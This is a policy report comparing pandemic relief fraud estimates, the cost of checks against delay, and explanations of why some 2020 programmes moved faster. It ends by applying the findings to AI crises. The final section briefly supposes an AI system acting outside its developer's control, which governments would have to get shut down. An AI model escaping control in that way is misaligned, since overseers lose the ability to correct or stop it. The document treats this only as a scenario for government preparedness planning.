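Only a court can establish fraud, so convictions are a minimum count. Auditors estimate the total by investigating a random sample of payments and scaling up the result, or by searching all the records for warning signs, such as dozens of applications from one address. They can also use sampling to estimate mistaken payments. Economists estimate unneeded support by comparing firms that got money with similar firms that did not. Using this method, Autor and colleagues found that at most about a third of the Paycheck Protection money lent in 2020 replaced lost wages. Some of the rest went to owners and creditors who needed it, but poor targeting probably still cost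 the programme more than fraud did.

### From $2 billion to $135 billion in unemployment fraud

The GAO has published four very different figures for fraud in American unemployment benefits.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $2.2 billion | Payment errors that the Labor Department judged likely to be fraud in 2022, leaving out the four emergency programmes |
| $5.3 billion | Fraudulent overpayments that states had identified by May 2023 |
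| Over $60 billion | The low end of the fraud rate in the regular programme, applied to all the programmes |
| $100 billion to $135 billion | An estimate for all programmes from April 2020 to May 2023, based on a sample of payments |

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) gives the highest figure, estimating that 11% to 15% of all benefits paid were fraudulent. GAO auditors reviewed a sample of payments, matched them against federal databases, and used a statistical model of claims and economic conditions to estimate fraud across all 53 states and territories.

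The Labor Department replied that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and objected to the sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). GAO defended its range as a 95% confidence interval. Such an interval accounts for sampling error, but not for auditors mistaking muddled claims for fraud. GAO tried to reduce that risk by checking suspicious cases against several data sources.

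The lower figures have clearer faults. GAO points out that the Labor Department's $2.2 billion figure omitted the emergency programmes, where states often had fewer records to check. The $60 billion estimate has a similar weakness, because GAO extrapolated it from the regular programme. The true total is therefore probably well above $60 billion, even if the Labor Department is right that GAO's range is too high.

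CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans* mentions another Labor Department figure, $164 billion, and calls it both improper payments and fraud. The safer reading is improper payments, which include honest mistakes.

### $200 billion or $36 billion in fraudulent loans?

The Small Business Administration (SBA) oversaw two large loan programmes. Private lenders made the Paycheck Protection loans. The SBA itself made Economic Injury Disaster Loans of up to $2 million at low interest, and paid businesses small advances that they did not have to repay.

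In June 2023 the agency's inspector general, Mike Ware, estimated that more than $200 billion from these programmes had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers, about two-thirds of it in disaster loans and advances. The agency disagreed. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) puts likely fraud at $36 billion, or 3% of the $1.2 trillion paid out. Its figures also cover two smaller programmes, for restaurants and live venues, which account for less than $0.3 billion of the likely fraud.

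Most of the gap comes from the difference between "potentially" and "likely" fraudulent. A potentially fraudulent loan has a warning sign, such as an internet address that many applicants share. The SBA calls a loan likely fraudulent only after further review, which often includes a manual check. The agency flagged more than $400 billion in applications and payments before its reviewers cleared most of them. In the Paycheck Protection Program, it raised alerts on 3.7 million loans and expected to refer 223,000 of them, about 6%, to the inspector general.

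The two methods can produce very different fraud rates. Suppose 500 of 10,000 loans are fraudulent, and a warning system flags 400 of them along with 950 of the 9,500 honest loans. An auditor who counts every flagged loan as fraud would report a rate of 13.5%, while one who investigates the flagged loans and excludes the honest ones would report 4%. The second figure is below the true rate of 5% because the system missed 100 fraudulent loans. It would be lower still if reviewers mistakenly cleared some well-disguised frauds.

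The SBA checked its fraud estimate against repayments, reasoning that someone who stole the money is unlikely to start paying it back. It projected that 85.6% of the disaster loans would receive at least one payment and that another 8.1% would receive none for honest reasons, such as the business closing. It treated the remaining 6.3%, about $24 billion, as possible fraud. Even if every loan without a payment were fraudulent, the total would be about $54 billion, far below the inspector general's estimate for these loans.

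This is a fair test for invented businesses and stolen identities, but it misses the many owners of real businesses who exaggerated their revenue to borrow more and could repay. The SBA also had a reason to prefer a low figure, especially one that dated 86% of the fraud to the previous administration. The true amount probably lies between the two estimates, and the repayments suggest that $200 billion is too high.

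### Lenders with little to lose

Lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program earned about $46 billion in fees, according to the SBA, and the rules largely protected them if a borrower had lied. They therefore had little reason to question applications and a financial reason to process as many as possible.

Some lenders approved many more suspicious loans than others. In a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Finance*, the economists John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan searched the programme's records for four warning signs: businesses that did not appear in official registers, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with those the business had reported to another federal programme. Loans with these signs were concentrated at certain online lenders, or FinTechs. The level of suspicious lending by FinTechs in 2021 was four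 times that at the start of the programme. Even so, the government forgave suspicious loans about as often as others.

Online lenders also served many very small businesses without an established banking relationship, including a large share of the Black-owned firms that got loans. Some of these lenders' customers probably had untidy records without being dishonest. But that is a weaker explanation for the large differences among online lenders, which suggest that a lender's own checks mattered.

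Britain gave its banks even less reason to be careful. The Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which opened in May 2020, let a small business borrow up to a quarter of its annual turnover, with a maximum of £50,000. The borrower stated the turnover, and nobody had to verify it. If the borrower did not repay, the government covered the whole loss. Lenders made 1.5 million of these loans, worth £46.5 billion, according to *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (HM Treasury, 2025), Tom Hayhoe's final report as Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner.

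Hayhoe told MPs that smaller banks tended to have higher default rates, and that one new bank had used the scheme to win customers (Public Accounts Committee, *Work of the COVID Counter-Fraud Commissioner*, 2026). Senior bankers had told him they were surprised by the 100% guarantee, while officials insisted that banks would have refused to take part with a smaller guarantee.

The default figures do not settle this argument. By September 2025, 27% of Bounce Back lending was in arrears or default, or the government had already paid the lender's claim. The figure was 4% in a scheme for small and medium-sized firms that left lenders with a fifth of the risk, but its borrowers were generally larger and lenders could be more selective. The Future Fund, which lent to young companies seeking investors, had a 26% default rate without any bank guarantee. Ordinary business failure therefore explains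 much of the Bounce Back loss. The official estimate of fraud and error in Bounce Back lending is up to £2.8 billion, less than a quarter of the value of the troubled loans.

### Britain's £10.9 billion

Hayhoe's report for HM Treasury gives £10.9 billion as the best estimate of fraud and error across British COVID-19 spending. This is about 3% of the £376 billion total, the same share the SBA estimated for its own programmes. The Public Sector Fraud Authority, which advises departments on fraud, believes the real loss is higher because the departments' estimates left out some risks.

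The estimate includes £324 million of suspected fraud in buying protective equipment but leaves out the far larger cost of usable equipment that nobody needed. Officials class that purchase as a bad decision rather than an error because the government had meant to buy the equipment. When one MP asked whether the estimate should also have covered waste, Hayhoe replied that her committee had already examined it.

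HMRC, the tax authority, estimates that 5% (about £4.9 billion) of the £98 billion it paid through furlough, the self-employment grants and a restaurant discount scheme was fraud or error. More than 56% of the £4.9 billion was error. An employer could easily miscalculate a furlough claim. HMRC told the public that it would not pursue simple mistakes, because it did not want to deter people from claiming.

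HMRC's estimated rate of incorrect claims is only slightly lower than the fraud rate in the Bounce Back scheme, where £2.8 billion is about 6% of the lending. The loan figure is more likely to be too low, because the methods for finding fraud in the loans often miss inflated turnover and money that borrowers spent on themselves, while HMRC used statistical modelling to estimate all the incorrect claims.

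### What governments got back

By the end of 2025, Britain had recovered £1.8 billion, or 17%, of the £10.9 billion it lost to fraud and mistaken payments. HMRC collected £1.3 billion of that, and all other departments combined collected £0.5 billion.

HMRC had an experienced investigation service and could check each claim against tax records. In 2021 it set up a taskforce of about 1,200 people at a cost of roughly £100 million, which recovered £692 million in two years. The business department had only two counter-fraud staff when the pandemic began. It hired an outside investigation service, NATIS, to pursue serious loan fraud. The Public Accounts Committee heard that this contract cost over £38 million and had recovered £7 million, with at most 17 convictions. Cases went through the criminal courts, which is slow and expensive, and the department did not supervise the work closely enough.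 It ended the contract in April 2026.

A cheaper method was to stop companies from dissolving. A company must normally settle its debts before it dissolves, but many applied to do so with a COVID-19 loan unpaid. The government objected to every such application, about 250,000 of them. Some 70,000 companies then repaid their loans or withdrew their applications, which may save around £0.9 billion. Another 180,000 were still blocked in late 2025. Many of these were honest businesses that had failed, but officials had no quick way to tell them apart from fraudsters.

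Haste in 2020 also made money harder to recover later. Some contracts for protective equipment had corrupted or missing attachments, so lawyers could not prove what the supplier had promised. Hayhoe agreed that the health department should abandon claims on 49 contracts worth £762 million because further legal action was unlikely to recover more than it cost.

Britain has since extended the time limit for civil claims over COVID-19 fraud from six years to twelve, through the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which became law in December 2025. Under the old limit, some claims would have expired in March 2026. The *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) reports that the Insolvency Service had disqualified 2,940 company directors over COVID-19 loans and secured criminal outcomes against 86 people. The Act's powers include civil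 fines and taking money from bank accounts, and a new investigation service planned to start using them in autumn 2026. HMRC still had more than 50 criminal investigations open in July 2026.

American states had recovered $1.2 billion of fraudulent unemployment payments by May 2023, about 1% of the fraud GAO estimated. The SBA reports recovering $30 billion, but this includes voluntary repayments by borrowers and money that banks returned, so it is not comparable with the agency's estimate of $36 billion in likely fraud. By May 2023 investigations into the two loan programmes had led to 1,011 indictments and 526 convictions. In 2022 Congress extended the time limit for prosecuting these cases to ten years, so prosecutors have until 2030 to bring charges over loans made in 2020.

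The Institute for Government (2026) argues that preparing to prevent fraud in the next crisis matters more than trying to recover the remaining money. The recovery rates support this, although HMRC's taskforce shows that a well-equipped agency can still collect several times what it spends.

### Which checks would have caused delay?

Some of the missing checks on pandemic spending would hardly have slowed it. Michael Horowitz, who chaired the federal committee overseeing that spending, was therefore too sweeping when he told Good Morning America that putting speed first had been "the wrong choice".

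The US Treasury ran a service called Do Not Pay, which compares names with federal records such as lists of people who have died or who owe the government money. The SBA did not use it for its pandemic loans in 2020, and 57,000 loans worth $3.6 billion went to recipients who appeared in the system, though a match does not prove fraud. From 2021 the agency held back any loan that matched until someone had resolved the concern, so only a small minority of borrowers had to wait. The SBA also did not check disaster loan applicants' tax records in 2020, because Congress had barred it from doing so.

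Britain had a similar gap. Each business could have only one Bounce Back Loan, but at first no lender could see whether an applicant had already borrowed from another. Cifas, a fraud prevention service, offered banks a shared check from 2 June 2020, and lenders had to use it from 25 June. By then, they had paid out about two-thirds of the money. Up to 2.3% of approved applications were duplicates. If these were typical in size, an earlier check could have stopped as much as £700 million in duplicate loans. Officials added a warning for inactive companies only in July, and did not begin a full assessment of the scheme's fraud risks until October.

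The British Business Bank, which ran the scheme, had warned ministers on 2 May that the timetable left no room for proper controls. Ministers ordered it to go ahead. The decision was defensible for the first few weeks because businesses were close to collapse, but that urgency did not justify leaving the same gaps open all summer.

Other checks would have delayed the money. Already overwhelmed state unemployment offices would have had to request and read documents from self-employed applicants. The SBA has carried out more than 3.4 million individual reviews since 2020. If each took half an hour, a team of 280 people would need over three years to finish them.

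Better checks appear to have helped reduce fraud in the later American programmes, though these also had more time. The SBA estimates that likely fraud fell from about 4% of the money in the first wave of aid to about 1% in the second. It was below 1% in the restaurant and venue programmes, which checked applicants against tax records before paying. But the restaurant fund opened more than seven weeks after Congress created it, and the first venue grants took about five months. Lenders also knew more about many borrowers in the second wave because they had received loans before.

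From the start, HMRC's computers used tax data to give every furlough claim a risk score. The agency still paid almost all claims within six working days.

### When is a check worth the wait?

A fraud check is worth its delay when the loss it prevents is greater than the harm of paying honest people late. Suppose 1,000 people apply for $2,000 each, and 100 of them are fraudsters. A check that catches half the fraudsters saves $100,000. If waiting costs each of the 900 honest applicants $50 a week in late fees and interest, each week of delay does $45,000 of harm, so the check is worth running if it takes less than about 16 days. If people are missing rent payments and the harm averages $200 a week for each applicant, the limit falls to about four days.

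The possibility of recovering stolen money later makes a slow check less attractive, because some of the loss is only temporary. With recovery, the longest worthwhile delay is:

(loss prevented × (1 − share recovered later)) ÷ harm per week of delay

| Share recovered later | Longest delay if waiting costs $50 a week | Longest delay if waiting costs $200 a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 days | 4 days |
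| 17%, as in Britain | 13 days | 3 days |
| 80% | 3 days | Less than a day |

The share recovered must be net of the cost of investigators and courts, and the NATIS contract cost more than it recovered. A government that plans to pay first and check later therefore needs investigators and legal powers ready before it pays. Britain and the American states recovered such a small share that later enforcement was a weak reason to skip checks beforehand.

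Automatically checking applicants against an existing list is almost always worthwhile. If the check costs $1 per applicant and causes no delay, it costs $1,000 in this example and pays for itself by stopping a single fraudster. This calculation leaves out honest people who are wrongly flagged, so a match should lead to a quick question, not an automatic refusal.

A check that stopped half of the estimated £2.8 billion in fraud and error in Bounce Back Loans would have saved about £930 per loan. If the check took two weeks, it would have been worthwhile only if the delay cost the average business less than that. The delay might have cost far more for a firm that could not pay its staff or rent in May 2020. A check lasting a day or two would have been much easier to justify.

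Paying in instalments can avoid much of this trade-off. In the example, the government could pay $500 a week for four weeks and run a two-week check at the same time. Honest applicants would get their money without delay, and each fraudster caught by the check would get $1,000 instead of $2,000. Hayhoe suggested that ministers could have done something similar with the Bounce Back scheme, by keeping the £25,000 limit they had first planned and offering more once they had seen how the first loans turned out.

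## Which explanations of institutional speed fit the record

In May 2020 British ministers accepted heavy losses to get loans to businesses within days. That spring they also put almost no limit on spending for protective equipment, yet nurses went without it for weeks. Willingness to lose money can't explain both results by itself. Other common explanations of speed also have cases that contradict them, but those cases count for little unless supporters of an explanation first state what would prove it wrong.

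### What each explanation predicts

Many accounts start from state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key to government pandemic responsiveness in Europe*, Besley and Dann (2023) argue that this ability depends partly on citizens who trust the state and comply voluntarily. Applied to a single agency, the explanation attributes speed to existing machinery. A body that had the staff, legal powers, records and payment or production systems for a task before 2020 should have been fast, and a newly built programme slow. A fast new programme or a slow old one counts against the explanation. A test has to judge the machinery as it stood before the crisis, because if people call it "suitable" only after it has worked, no result could count against the explanation.

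Another explanation is that agencies move faster when they can act on their own authority and need few approvals. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, described in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) how some American agencies won this autonomy by building a reputation for competence. Francis Fukuyama argued in 2013 that agencies can have too much autonomy or too little, and critics of excessive procedure stress the danger of too little. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that American law keeps adding procedures to make agencies legitimate and leaves them less able to act. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped lead a team that California sent into its struggling unemployment office in 2020, made a similar case about public software in *Recoding America* (2023). If they are right, it should be rare to find a slow agency that needed few approvals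 or a fast one that needed many.

Three more explanations concern money, people and the work itself:

- **Tolerance of loss.** A body should be faster if its funder or regulator accepts in advance that some money or products will turn out to be useless. A free-spending body that still delivers late counts against this.
- **Expertise inside the team.** A body should be faster if the people making decisions have worked with the product or process before. Slow experts and fast amateurs count against this.
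- **The nature of the task.** Moving money or issuing one order should be fast, while anything that depends on factories, shipping or hospital staff should be slow. Late payments and early goods count against this.

If experience with SARS or MERS explains institutional speed, countries that had it should have moved faster than similar countries that didn't. That experience does little to explain why agencies within one country moved at different speeds.

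Leadership is the hardest explanation to test, because people usually decide that a leader was good after seeing the result. *Driving the COVID-19 response from the center*, a World Bank paper (Kunicova 2020), at least describes good leadership in terms that an observer could check beforehand. The head of government should be directly involved, the coordinating unit should have a narrow mandate, and problems should reach ministers only when lower levels can't solve them. If luck explains speed, a body that did well at one task should do no better than others at the next.

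In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity thesis, which holds that a threatened organisation takes in less information, centralises control and falls back on familiar responses. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews four decades of research and concludes that scholars still need to clarify which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. Rigidity may not require a threat at all, since *Do reputational threats influence the rigidity of US agencies* reports that agencies with fast-changing reputations became more rigid even when the change was neutral or positive.

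*The COVID-19 pandemic as a game changer for public administration and leadership* (Ansell, Sørensen and Torfing, 2021) calls the opposite behaviour robust governance. A robust organisation keeps its goals during a disruption but changes how it pursues them.

Both kinds of behaviour occurred in 2020. The FDA relied on a single CDC test, as it had in earlier outbreaks, while Britain's tax authority took on the new task of paying workers' wages. But neither theory is clear enough about which organisations will become rigid and which will adapt, so it is easier to find examples of them in the record than to test them against it.

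### Did effective governments lock down later?

Statistical studies can compare far more governments than case studies can. Most of them measure how soon a country restricted public life.

Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, compared up to 31 European states until 1 April 2020. They measured speed mainly by how many confirmed cases a country had when it closed schools or imposed a national lockdown, and quality of government by World Bank ratings of areas such as public administration and the rule of law. A country that scored one standard deviation higher on government effectiveness, a typical difference within the group, had almost 200% more cases when it closed its schools. That is nearly three times as many, or a delay of about five days if cases double every three days. A country that scored one standard deviation higher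 on trust between citizens had 240% more cases. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Corona crisis*, Romania, Bulgaria and Slovakia acted when they knew of at most 20 to 30 infections, while the Netherlands, Germany and France waited longer.

Toshkov and his co-authors suggest that weaker governments knew they could not cope with a large outbreak, while stronger ones were overconfident. Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira-Font (2020), in *The effect of health and economic costs on governments' policy responses*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. In their model, a government that expects its hospitals to overflow never gains by delaying a lockdown. If it waits anyway, it must have underestimated the virus or overestimated its hospitals. Across 36 OECD countries, each additional percentage point of GDP spent on health care went with about 17 more confirmed cases per million people at the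 time of the first hard measures, compared with an average of 68. Countries that depended more on trade and tourism also waited longer, presumably because they had more to lose.

Health spending is a poor measure of confidence, though, because countries that spend more may also test more. The same problem affects the European result. Suppose two countries lock down at the same point in their epidemics, but the more effective government finds 30% of infections and the other finds 10%. The first will have three times as many confirmed cases, which would account for the entire gap that Toshkov and colleagues found. They argue that their method needs only a correlation between confirmed and undetected cases across countries, but that isn't enough if countries with better governments find a larger share of their infections.

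Counting days from the first confirmed case can still make better-governed countries look slow. *Governance Indicators Explain Discrepancies in COVID-19 Data* reports that these countries detected and reported cases an average of 34 days earlier than badly governed ones. They could therefore appear to have taken longer to respond even if they acted on the same date as everyone else.

When Toshkov and his co-authors adjusted for the date of the first case, national wealth and hospital capacity, more effective governments had about twice as many cases at school closure as less effective ones, rather than three times as many. In one of the two versions, the link was only borderline statistically significant. They describe their results as promising hypotheses, which seems right.

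### Other samples, other answers

Studies of other countries found the reverse. *Governance in Crisis* (Abdel-Motaal and Chun, 2025) sorted countries worldwide into three groups by quality of government and found that those in the best-governed group closed schools soonest after their first cases. Early detection can't explain this result, because finding the first case sooner should have made those countries look slower.

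In *Exploring the relationship between national governance indicators and speed of initial government response*, Nagasivam, Fryatt and colleagues (2022) studied 116 low- and middle-income countries. They called a response quick if the country reached 25 points out of 100 on an Oxford University index of containment and health policies within a week of its first case or of the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March 2020, whichever came first. A country could reach that score by closing its borders, cancelling all public events and running an information campaign. By this test, 57 countries were quick and 59 were slow.

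One more point of government effectiveness, on a scale that ran from −2.5 to 1.0 in this sample, multiplied the odds of a quick response by about 14. The size of this effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 52). A typical difference between these countries, about 0.66 points, would multiply the odds by nearly six. Before adjustment for other factors, however, a full point multiplied the odds by only 1.4, which could easily have been chance. The large effect appeared only when the analysis included factors such as political stability, which lowered the odds. Well-run countries also tend to be stable, so the result depends on separating the effects of two things that usually go together.

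The two findings on effectiveness could both be true. A poor country may need basic administrative capacity to act at all, while in rich countries more capacity may mainly make governments more confident. Neither study tested this, since one covered only Europe and the other left out rich countries.

Surprisingly, Nagasivam and colleagues found that the 17 countries with earlier cases of SARS or MERS had about one-fifth the odds of a quick response. Their sample excludes China, and its income limit leaves out South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, the usual examples of countries that learned from experience. The study treats a country that had a few imported cases the same as one that had a serious outbreak. Some of the 17, such as Thailand and Vietnam, found their first COVID-19 case in January, when almost no government outside China was closing anything. The researchers adjusted for whether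 the first case came before 11 March but not for how long before. In a comparison of 152 countries, past deaths from SARS, MERS or Ebola made no significant difference either way.

In that wider comparison, governments tightened restrictions faster in collectivist societies, where people put more weight on obligations to a group. The link between collectivism and speed was stronger where citizens trusted the government. Speed was measured by how quickly a country approached its own strictest level, so a government whose restrictions were never strict could still count as fast. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a research review, notes that democracy and media freedom did not predict speed in the same data.

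Findings on politics conflict as well:

- **Stability.** De Simone and Mourao (2021), in *What determines governments' response time to COVID-19*, counted the days from the first case to limits on internal travel in 149 countries. Stable countries were quicker, whereas among the 116 poorer countries the unstable ones were. Wealth and a strong rule of law went with delay.
- **Ideology.** In Toshkov's study, governments led by more authoritarian parties acted sooner. *Comparing 31 European Countries Responses to the Covid-19 Crisis* found no significant link between such preferences and policy.
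- **Checks on government.** Coalition partners, minority government and a second legislative chamber made no significant difference in Toshkov's data, though decentralised countries were slower. The other 31-country comparison also found that checks and balances mattered little for how strict the rules were.

Parliaments and coalition partners seem to have stood aside in March 2020, often by granting emergency powers, so the number of formal vetoes in a constitution is a poor guide to how many signatures a purchase needed. Plümper and Neumayer note in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe* that, in empirical studies, political science theories had very little success in explaining Europe's early response.

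### Why lockdown dates don't measure delivery

Even a perfect study of lockdown dates would leave most of the question open, because a government can decide to lock down without having test kits, masks or a working payment system. The Oxford index records testing policy but not whether people can get a test. In February 2020 the United States quickly barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, but the test kits the CDC sent out that month were faulty.

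An early lockdown may even indicate weak delivery, because a government that can't test, trace contacts or expand its hospitals has few other ways to slow an epidemic. The Loop's *Headline data suggests low-income states are coping better with the pandemic* reports that low-income countries responded comparatively quickly, while richer ones generally locked down only after they had many cases. In a high-trust country, ministers may also choose advice over compulsion because they expect people to follow the advice. The index would then record that choice as delay, whether or not it was wise.

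The findings on health differ from those on speed. *COVID-19 and the state* (2021) found that more effective states had better health outcomes, as expected, after controlling for other relevant factors. Abdel-Motaal and Chun likewise found lower mortality and wider vaccine coverage in well-governed countries at every income level. Capable governments may therefore have been slow to impose restrictions but good at much of the later response.

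### Twelve cases against five explanations

Testing explanations of delivery requires comparing programmes rather than countries. The table below compares each of twelve programmes from the earlier sections with similar efforts. A cross marks a case that the explanation gets wrong, because the programme was slow with the condition present or fast without it.

| Case | Result | Existing machinery | Few approvals | Losses accepted | Expert team | Money or one order |
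|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stimulus payments | Fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada's emergency benefit | Fast | No ✗ | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| US extra weeks of unemployment benefits | Slow | Yes ✗ | No | Unclear | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ |
| British Vaccine Taskforce | Fast | No ✗ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No ✗ |
| British Antivirals Taskforce | Slow | No | Yes ✗ | No | Unclear | No |
| EU vaccine buying | Slow | No | No | Yes ✗ | No | No |
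| British PPE Cell | Slow | No | No | Yes ✗ | No | No |
| CDC test kit | Slow | Unclear | Yes ✗ | Unclear | Yes ✗ | No |
| South Korean test kits | Fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No ✗ |
| RECOVERY drug trial | Fast | Yes | No ✗ | Yes | Yes | No ✗ |
| Fast Grants | Fast | No ✗ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| London Nightingale hospital | Fast to open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No ✗ |

The nature of the task fits the record worst, failing as an explanation in five of twelve cases. Buying vaccines, approving test kits and enrolling hospital patients all required many organisations to coordinate, yet each was done quickly somewhere. Existing machinery fails in four of the eleven cases that can be coded. Defenders of this explanation could count Canada's benefit as a fit, since the government already knew how to pay people by direct deposit, but Fast Grants and the Vaccine Taskforce are harder to reconcile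 with it.

The idea that institutions moved fast when they needed few approvals does not fit three of the twelve cases. The FDA authorised the CDC's test kit the day after receiving the complete request, but the kit still failed. The RECOVERY trial moved fast even though it needed consent from funders, regulators and an ethics committee. Its researchers sought these approvals at the same time, so the number of approvals may matter less than whether each has to wait for the one before.

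Expertise and tolerance of loss each fail to explain two of the ten cases that can be coded. The EU and the PPE Cell committed money freely to goods that might prove useless, but neither had enough people who understood the factories. The CDC's coronavirus specialists knew how to design a test but not how to mass-produce one.

Much of the disagreement disappears once decision time is separated from delivery time. Requiring few approvals and tolerating losses mainly shorten decisions. Delivery time depends on machinery and the nature of the task. The PPE Cell could commit billions within weeks, but that did not speed up a glove factory in Malaysia. Expertise helps with both, because a team that knows the product can reject a supplier who won't deliver.

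The table has no column for previous outbreaks because South Korea is the clearest case among the twelve, and its advantage came from a law passed after MERS, so it also counts as a case of existing machinery. Germany tested widely without such an experience. Britain's experience of swine flu left it with trial designs that informed RECOVERY, but also with a stockpile meant for influenza.

### Cases that differ in only a few ways

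Fast Grants and the CDC differ in almost every way, so comparing them is less informative than comparing cases that involve the same people, place or agency.

The best comparison comes from a single drug trial, RECOVERY. In March 2020 it enrolled its first patient less than two weeks after the first draft of its plan. For the antiviral molnupiravir, its leaders later took 104 days to get from their first request to enrolling a patient. They had the same hospitals, data systems and expertise, and by then far more practice, but they had lost official support and the sense of emergency. The comparison isn't perfect, because molnupiravir was new and scarce, while hospitals already stocked dexamethasone, which the trial had tested earlier. Still, infrastructure, expertise and the trial's own leadership can't account for the difference in speed.

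A second comparison is between two parts of the British effort to buy protective equipment, the PPE Cell and Paul Deighton's programme for domestic production. Deighton's programme kept the Cell's eight steps but gave each manufacturer a single team, and it had its first aprons in 25 days. It also had an easier market, since its factories were in Britain and it faced no export bans. Even so, it cut the waiting between steps without removing any of them, which supports the view, as RECOVERY does, that approvals can be made faster without dropping steps.

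British wage support is the clearest evidence that institutions moved faster when they already had the systems they needed. The tax authority opened the furlough scheme 17 days faster than the scheme for the self-employed, with the same ministers, staff and willingness to spend. The main difference was that it had regular payroll reports for employees but only annual tax returns for the self-employed.

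The speed of American unemployment offices is harder to explain. With the same staff and computers, they took twice as long to start paying the extra weeks of benefits as they did to start paying the $600 supplement, although they already had every claimant's record. Federal instructions for the extra weeks came later, but that accounts for only six days of the gap. None of the explanations in the table covers what an overloaded office chooses to do first.

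The two British taskforces suggest something similar. Both had an outside chair and a panel of ministers, but only the first was buying something ministers badly wanted.

These pairs also limit how much national leadership can explain. Boris Johnson was prime minister throughout the British cases, including both taskforces, and Donald Trump was president when the stimulus payments went out quickly and the extra unemployment benefits slowly. Leaders of individual teams may have mattered more. Kate Bingham chose well among vaccines, but by the odds experts gave her in April 2020, the same choices had about a one-in-three chance of yielding no vaccine. If they had failed, people would have described the same leadership very differently.

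### How far twelve cases can go

The "few approvals" explanation fits nine of the twelve cases. Coin flips would do at least that well about 7% of the time. But the table tests five explanations, and if all five were worthless and independent, there would be roughly a 32% chance that at least one would fit nine or more cases. The differences between the explanations are smaller still, so the table can't rank them. None of the five conditions is enough on its own, since each was present in at least one slow programme. Existing machinery, few approvals and a simple task aren't necessary, since each was missing from at least one fast programme. Expertise and tolerance of loss might be necessary, because no fast programme in the table clearly lacked them.

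The coding is also open to bias. Anyone who knows that the Vaccine Taskforce succeeded will find it easier to call its team expert and its approvals few. In the cells marked "Unclear", a supporter's judgement could change whether a case fits the explanation. A fairer test would start from a full list of the programmes one government launched in March and April 2020. Researchers would then code the conditions from documents written at the time, without knowing how each programme turned out.

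Such a list would also reduce a second bias. The Vaccine Taskforce and RECOVERY are famous for succeeding and the PPE Cell for failing so expensively, and inquiries, journalists and the leaders themselves have written about all three at length. Dozens of small teams probably needed few approvals and had generous budgets and good experts, but produced nothing and left hardly any record. If so, the table makes those conditions look more effective than they were.

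How the result column is scored can also change which explanation fits best. The London Nightingale opened in eleven days but treated only 57 patients. If it is scored on patients treated rather than opening date, four explanations each have one more miss, while "nature of the task" has one fewer and overtakes "existing machinery". On speed alone, the FDA's authorisation of hydroxychloroquine would count as fast, although the drug did not work. The Antivirals Taskforce counts as slow, although the Treasury's reluctance would have saved money if it had lasted.

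## 2023 to 2026: what the record predicts for an AI crisis

An AI crisis is an emergency in which an AI system causes serious harm, or helps people cause it, faster than ordinary government procedures can respond. Something similar to each of the following three kinds happened in 2026. In a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks, governments have to find out who is under attack, tell organisations how to defend themselves, and send specialists and money to those that can't cope. If a company releases a dangerous model, or someone steals one, governments have to establish what it can do, stop its distribution and protect the most likely targets. If an AI system acts outside its developer's control, governments have to learn of the incident, get the system shut down and find out how it happened.

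*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) also considers AI-assisted biological attacks and the use of AI to concentrate power. Neither has yet tested a government's response.

### Predictions from 2020

Most of these tasks resemble something governments did during the pandemic. Orders under existing law and payments through existing systems were often quick, while data, guidance and anything that needed scarce equipment or trained staff usually came late. If the resemblance holds, tasks in an AI crisis should divide the same way. In the table, "quick" means within about a month of the first clear signal of trouble, and "slow" means two months or more.

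| Task in an AI crisis | Nearest pandemic counterpart | Time it took | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a company to withdraw a model | Britain's first lockdown | 10 days after the scale of spread was clear | Quick |
| Pay organisations that an attack has shut down | US stimulus payments; British furlough | 14 days; 31 days | Quick |
| Measure independently what a model can do, or how far attacks have spread | Britain's infection survey | 124 days after the virus's genome appeared | Slow |
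| Collect reports of incidents | US law requiring laboratories to report every COVID-19 test | About 4 months to take full effect | Slow |
| Publish technical guidance | World Health Organization's advice on masks | 63 days behind the CDC's | Slow |
| Supply scarce hardware or expert staff | Britain's Ventilator Challenge | About 4 months for 15,000 machines | Slow |

These predictions would be less credible if a government took months to issue an order it already had the power to issue, or if a government had complete incident reports within days. The prediction about measurement is the least certain, because most of the infection survey's delay came before ministers decided to run it.

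The events of 2023 to 2026 are a first test of the pattern seen during COVID-19. Because they have already happened, a good fit is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

### Britain's AI taskforce

In April 2023, five months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose AI systems behind such chatbots. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the government's announcement, presented the Vaccine Taskforce as the model. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised him the same kind of delegated authority that the Vaccine Taskforce had. Computer Weekly reported that the director, Ollie Ilott, had led the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 strategy team in the first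 year of the pandemic.

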